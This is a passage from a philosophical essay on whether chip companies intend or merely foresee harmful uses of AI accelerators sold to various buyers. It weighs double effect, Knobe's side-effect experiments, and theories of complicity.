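In *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025), the legal scholar Elise Bant sets out a model in which a company shows its state of mind through the systems, policies and practices it actually follows. Two judges of the High Court of Australia used similar reasoning in a 2024 case about a college. To make more profit, the college had removed two controls that protected students from exploitation. The court held that it could infer the college's intention from the design of the system, according to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules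 on corporate systems unconscionability*. Before this, proving corporate fraud in Australia meant finding guilty individuals at the top, as Bant explains in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (2024).

This approach suits chip companies quite well. A company can replace its chief executive while orders are pending, and it would be strange if that changed the purpose of every order at once. Sales targets and approval rules usually outlast the people who wrote them. A company that checked C's civilian demand but dropped the check after finding that it reduced orders would look a lot like the college.

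But a bonus scheme that pays for volume and ignores who uses the chips shows only that the company doesn't care about military use, not that it aims at it. To show intention, the company's plans would have to rely on the harmful use, as they would if only military buying could meet its sales forecast. I would therefore apply the failure test to the forecasts and approvals that the company acts on. A salesman's private hopes don't become the company's intention just because he works there, though they may if his managers know about them and plan around the orders he brings in.

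### Can a company choose a flattering description?

A company could name a respectable purpose for almost any sale afterwards. NVIDIA's 2024 statement that its platforms are "intended for socially beneficial purposes" may well be sincere, but a company with worse aims could publish the same sentence. The closeness problem makes such claims easier to defend, because philosophers have no agreed rule for rejecting an overly convenient description of what someone intends.

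Monge and Hsieh answer that a company's internal documents can reveal the plan behind its public account. Their example is McWane, an American maker of iron pipe fittings. When a rival, Star, entered the market for American-made fittings in 2009, McWane told distributors that those who bought from anyone else could lose their rebates and wait up to twelve weeks for deliveries. Regulators found that McWane had unlawfully protected its monopoly, and an appeals court agreed in 2015.

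Every company that competes successfully takes business from its rivals, so Star's losses alone don't prove that McWane intended to harm it. A firm that makes a better or cheaper fitting foresees that its rival will suffer, but its plan would work just as well if the rival found other customers. McWane's documents showed that it wanted to stop Star from growing large enough to compete effectively. If Star had grown that large anyway, McWane's policy would have failed, so McWane intended the harm to Star.

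Documents could settle some questions about a chip company too. The company might say publicly that C needs accelerators for online shopping while including orders from missile laboratories in its own forecast. The forecast would be better evidence, because the company would have ordered components and hired staff based on it.

However, outsiders rarely see such papers until a regulator or a court demands them, and a company that expects such a demand will teach its staff to write careful emails. Sources of income are harder to disguise, so the payday lender's dependence on repeat borrowing is good evidence of what it intends. Even so, a government that must soon decide whether to license a sale will often know little about the seller's intentions, although the seller's own directors can read the forecast before they sign.

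### Does disapproval shape the verdict?

Even if we had all the documents, we might call a harm "intended" partly because we already thought the sale was wrong. The best evidence for this worry is Knobe's (2003) *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, which tested it on people in a public park in Manhattan.

Each of 78 people read one of two randomly assigned versions of the story about the company chairman who approves a profitable programme without caring how it will affect the environment. Of those who read that the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, while only 23% of those who read that it helped the environment said he had helped it intentionally.

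To test whether this result was specific to companies, Knobe gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order moved them into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, only 30% said he had done that intentionally.

Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the chairman and the lieutenant deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the effect intentional. Knobe suggests that this difference may explain the difference in how people use the word "intentional".

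The result has held up well. *The Knobe Effect* lists early studies that found the same effect with other stories, in another culture and with children. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a large project to repeat well-known psychology experiments, tested the chairman story on nearly 8,000 people and found a difference at least as big as Knobe's.

A chip seller that only wants revenue is in much the same position as the chairman. Suppose twelve jurors answered as the people in the park did. If the chips contributed to a disaster the seller had foreseen, about ten jurors would say the seller caused it intentionally. If the chips contributed to a malaria drug the seller had foreseen but cared nothing about, about three would say the seller helped the patients intentionally, even though its reasoning was the same in both cases.

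McIntyre, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees a problem for double effect: if we call a death "intended" because we think that causing it was wrong, we can't then use the intention to explain why it was wrong. Suppose someone diverts a trolley onto a track where it will kill a workman, just to save a rare wildflower. We may feel inclined to say that he intended the workman's death, though we wouldn't say so if he had diverted it to save five people.

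Defenders of the doctrine can point out that Knobe asked about the word "intentionally", which is looser than the idea they need. T. M. Scanlon notes in *Intention and Permissibility* (Scanlon and Dancy, 2000) that in one sense we do a thing intentionally if we merely know we are doing it, while in a narrower sense our intention is our reason for acting. The chairman knew about the harm, but it wasn't his reason for acting. The failure test also gives the same answer in both stories, because his programme would have made just as much money if the environment had stayed as it was.

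So the experiment gives us reason to distrust our first reaction to a sale, but not to give up the distinction between intended and foreseen effects. One useful precaution is to ask the same question about a benefit instead of a harm. Someone who says that NVIDIA intends the military use of its chips in China should be willing to say, on equally good evidence, that it intends the medical research done with them there. Likewise, admirers who say that NVIDIA intends the cures its chips help produce should apply the same standard to the dangers.

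The precaution helps less when people disagree about what the seller's means are. If one person thinks a company is selling "computing power" and another thinks it is selling "the ability to design weapons", they will get different answers from the failure test. Disapproval may well have influenced which description each chose.

### Thomson, Scanlon and McIntyre

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon argue that even if we knew exactly what someone intended, we could not judge from that whether the act was permissible.

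Thomson imagines a dying patient in great pain who wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. Some defenders of double effect would say that the doctor may give it to relieve the pain but not to bring about the death. Thomson finds it absurd that the permissibility of the injection could depend on the doctor's intention. A doctor who dislikes the patient and is delighted to be rid of him has a serious fault, but it doesn't follow that the patient should have to wait for a kinder doctor.

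Scanlon adds an example that Thomson suggested, in which a commander asks the prime minister whether a bombing raid is morally permissible. The raid will destroy a munitions factory and kill some civilians nearby, and the deaths will probably weaken public support for the war. The prime minister would hardly answer that it depends on whether the commander would intend the deaths or merely foresee them.

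Suppose, similarly, that a chip company's directors ask their lawyer whether they may sell to customer B, the frontier developer. The reply "That depends on what you are hoping for" would sound strange. A sensible lawyer would ask about the danger, the benefits and the precautions. The idea behind this criticism, as the philosopher Holton puts it, is that someone deciding whether an act is permissible should look outward, to the action.

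Scanlon still has to explain why intention seems to matter so much in other cases. In one of his examples, a patient will die without a certain medicine, and five others need transplants and could be saved with this patient's organs if he died soon. Almost everyone agrees that the hospital may not withhold the medicine to obtain the organs. But if the five need the same medicine instead, and there is not enough for all six, the hospital may give it to the five and let the one die. A natural explanation is that the hospital would intend the patient's death only in the transplant case.

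Scanlon explains it differently. We have a duty to give people the medicine they need, with some exceptions. A hospital may withhold medicine from one patient if it needs the same medicine to save five others, but the usefulness of the patient's organs does not justify withholding it. The hospital can work this out from the facts about the patients, without examining its own motives.

Scanlon (2008) argues in *Moral Dimensions* that double effect has an "illusory appeal", which comes from confusing two uses of a moral principle. In his account, we use principles to decide what to do and, afterwards, to criticise how someone decided. A person's intention matters to the criticism because it shows what they treated as a reason. Markoč (2016) similarly holds that our intentions may show what kind of people we are but are never themselves a reason why an act is permitted or forbidden.

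McIntyre reaches a related conclusion from the doctrine's standard examples. A doctor may give strong painkillers to a dying patient because the patient is terminally ill, is in severe pain and has agreed to the treatment. None of these reasons comes from double effect. She adds that the example rests on a false medical assumption, since opioids given in proper doses rarely hasten death. She and other critics argue that once we have spelled out principles about consent, urgent need and so on, those principles are enough to justify the examples without double effect.

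Much the same seems true of chips. A seller should find out who its customers are, reduce the danger where it can and refuse sales that add too much risk, whatever its intentions. Someone could arrive at all of these duties without knowing the doctrine of double effect.

### Three replies

William FitzPatrick replied in 2012 that the doctrine doesn't have to depend on what a particular person is thinking. We can ask instead whether a good person could do the act for a good reason, without intending the harm. A good pilot could bomb a factory because it makes munitions, but couldn't bomb a street of houses with no military value, because the only thing to gain from that is the effect of the deaths. On this view, a pilot who bombs the factory because he hates the civilians nearby does something permissible for a terrible reason.

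This lets the prime minister answer the commander by examining the plan rather than the commander's intentions. It also keeps a role for the distinction between means and side effects, since that distinction determines which good reasons are available. Suppose the factory is too small to justify the deaths by itself, and the raid seems worthwhile only because the deaths would frighten the public. A good pilot would then have no acceptable reason to fly. Scanlon would presumably forbid this raid too, on the ground that frightening people by killing their neighbours is not a benefit that can justify an exception. The two philosophers disagree more about why a raid is wrong than about which raids are wrong.

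In *Defending Double Effect* (2011), Ralph Wedgwood defends the view that the reason against causing a harm is stronger when people intend it than when they merely foresee it, because they are more fully involved in it as agents. Someone who intends a harm tries to bring it about and will change what they are doing if it becomes less likely. Jeff McMahan, in a 2009 article on terrorism and war, also resists the conclusion that intention is irrelevant to whether an act is permissible.

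Traditional defenders can go further by appealing to Aquinas's view, quoted in *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, that moral acts "take their species according to what is intended". On this view, the kind doctor and the malicious one perform different kinds of act, even though they give the same injection.

Anyone who takes this line has to answer Thomson's example of the patient. They could say that the malicious doctor acts wrongly but that nobody should stop her, because the patient needs the drug. This is coherent, but it would mean that the patient is entitled to ask for an act the doctor is not permitted to perform. The prime minister's answer may also sound strange for a simpler reason. People who sincerely ask whether a plan is permissible are usually looking for a good reason to carry it out, so we don't think to ask about their bad reasons.

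### Two sellers and one sale

Suppose either of two companies could sell B a million accelerators, at the same price and with the same precautions. One wants the revenue. The owner of the other hopes that news of the order will frighten B's rivals, and perhaps some governments, into an arms race that will multiply the company's sales.

For Thomson and Scanlon, either both companies may make the sale or neither may. The company that wants an arms race is worse, but patients who need a drug that B is developing shouldn't have to wait for a supplier with better intentions. FitzPatrick's question leads to the same conclusion, because if a good agent could sell B these chips for a good reason, the sale is permissible whoever makes it.

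On Wedgwood's view, the verdicts on the two companies' sales can differ, but only within limits. The second company intends a race but not a catastrophe, which would end its sales. Its sale is therefore harder to justify under double effect only if the race is itself a kind of harm. That is plausible if racing developers skip safety tests. We can then suppose that all the danger comes through the race, and that we count that danger double when the seller intends the race.

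As before, let the sale bring benefits worth 10,000 lives, and let the possible catastrophe kill 8 billion people.

| Added risk | Expected deaths | Counted double | Company that wants revenue | Company that wants a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 1,600 | May sell | May sell |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 16,000 | May sell | May not sell |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | May not sell | May not sell |

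Intention changes the answer only when the added risk is between 0.625 and 1.25 in a million. A larger weight would widen this range, and an absolute ban on intending such a race would forbid the second company's sale at any level of risk. But a sale that is far too dangerous is wrong even if the seller only wanted the money.

The example also assumes that the two companies behave identically, which they probably wouldn't for long. The company that wants a race has a reason to publicise B's order, offer B's rivals quick delivery and lobby against any agreement to slow down. These are further acts with their own effects, and Scanlon can condemn them without mentioning intention. A regulator who discovered the owner's hopes would have good reason to watch this company more closely, because intention can be excellent evidence of what a seller will do next, even if it doesn't make today's sale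 impermissible.

Holton tries to restore a role for intention through moral resolutions, the commitments people make in calm moments so that they won't give way under pressure. A chip company could resolve never to stoke a race in order to sell chips. In a bad quarter, somebody will argue cleverly that one small push would do no harm, but a company with a firm rule about its own aims doesn't have to refute that argument every time.

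I find FitzPatrick's question more useful for judging a single sale than asking what the seller intended. It keeps the plausible part of double effect, and outsiders can answer it without access to the company's internal communications. It doesn't settle how much to blame a seller who had a good reason available but acted on a bad one.

### Judging sellers by what they foresee or join in

Other standards put much less weight on what the seller wants. The simplest holds a company responsible for harmful uses that it could reasonably foresee and that its goods made possible, which is roughly what Uniacke proposes. Under this standard, a company that wants revenue and one that wants a race bear the same responsibility for the same order. The standard is incomplete, though, because it gives no test for when a foreseeable risk is worth taking. The law of negligence adds a duty of reasonable care.

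Christopher Kutz takes another approach in *Complicity* (2000). He holds that people are accountable for the wrongs others do, or the harms others cause, when they intentionally take part in them. In the 1945 bombing of Dresden, one of his examples, there were so many aircraft that almost no single crew made a difference to the firestorm, but every crew took part in the raid. This standard requires only an intention to play a part in a shared project, so a crew member who hoped that nobody would die would still be accountable.

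Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin don't require even that. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they argue that a person can be complicit by knowingly contributing to someone else's wrongdoing, without sharing its purpose. They suggest that the blame depends on several factors, roughly as follows:

$$\text{blame} = (R \times B \times C) + (R \times S)$$

Here *R* is how responsible the helper is for helping, which depends on knowledge and free choice. *B* is how bad the wrong is, *C* is how much the help contributes to it, and *S* is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody could fill in exact numbers, but a seller who doesn't share the purpose, and so has an *S* of zero, can still be seriously to blame through the first part of the sum. If the seller neither knew nor should have known, *R* is zero and the seller isn't to blame at all.

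This is blame before we consider any justification. Lepora and Goodin discuss aid agencies in the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide. Some of the killers controlled the camps and took a share of the supplies. An agency that stayed was helping murderers to regroup, but it may still have been right to stay because thousands of other people needed food.

Complicity also weakens the excuse that a rival would have made the sale. List notes that when a group votes by a wide margin, no single voter changes the result, yet we don't conclude that nobody was responsible. Under a better test he mentions, a person's contribution counts if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. If B needs two million chips and three companies each supply a million, B could have managed without any one of them. Each company's chips still pass this test,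 because together with one other company's they were just enough.

| | A, the small buyer | B, the frontier developer | C, the buyer in a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | May sell, with ordinary checks | May sell if the benefits justify the added risk and the seller takes precautions | As for B, unless the seller's plan relies on harmful military use |
| Foreseeable use | Not responsible for a misuse nobody could foresee | Responsible for the added risk | Responsible for military use that it could have discovered |
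| Kutz | Not a participant | Accountable if it has joined B's project | Accountable if it has joined a military project |
| Lepora and Goodin | Not complicit | Complicit if B is reckless | Complicit if it knew, or should have known, of a wrongful use |

The sale to A is acceptable under all of these standards. A company that filled thousands of small orders without any checks would be open to criticism under all of them, at least once some of the chips had foreseeably reached dangerous buyers.

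Double effect and Kutz's principle can lead to very different judgments about sales to B. A seller that only delivers chips may be just an outsider who makes B's work easier, and Kutz treats such help as a harder case. But a seller that owns shares in B, sends engineers to speed up its training runs and designs future chips around its needs has plainly joined B's project. On Kutz's principle, it is accountable for harm that B causes through that project, even if nobody planned the harm and another supplier could have done the same. Under double effect, the seller could still argue that the catastrophe was a side effect and that the benefits justified the risk. It could also offer a justification under Kutz's principle, but it couldn't treat the harm as B's responsibility alone.

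If B loses control of a model despite taking every reasonable precaution, B may have done nothing wrong. In that case, neither Lepora and Goodin's standard nor the older account of cooperation would apply. The foreseeability standard still applies, because the seller knew that the sale added to the danger.

The choice of standard matters most for C. Under double effect, a seller can say that C's civilian work explains its orders and that any military use is foreseen but not intended. The seller must still show that the sale is proportionate and that it took precautions, but it has avoided the most serious charge. Under the foreseeability standard, the seller's aims are irrelevant. If a few questions would have revealed that C shares an address with a weapons laboratory, the seller is responsible for what the laboratory does with the chips.

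Lepora and Goodin would add that the military use has to be wrongful. A state may arm itself for defence, and a seller who helps it do so is not complicit in a crime merely because the buyer's and seller's governments are rivals. Anyone who condemns the sale to C therefore has to say what C's armed forces are likely to do with the chips, and why it would be wrong.
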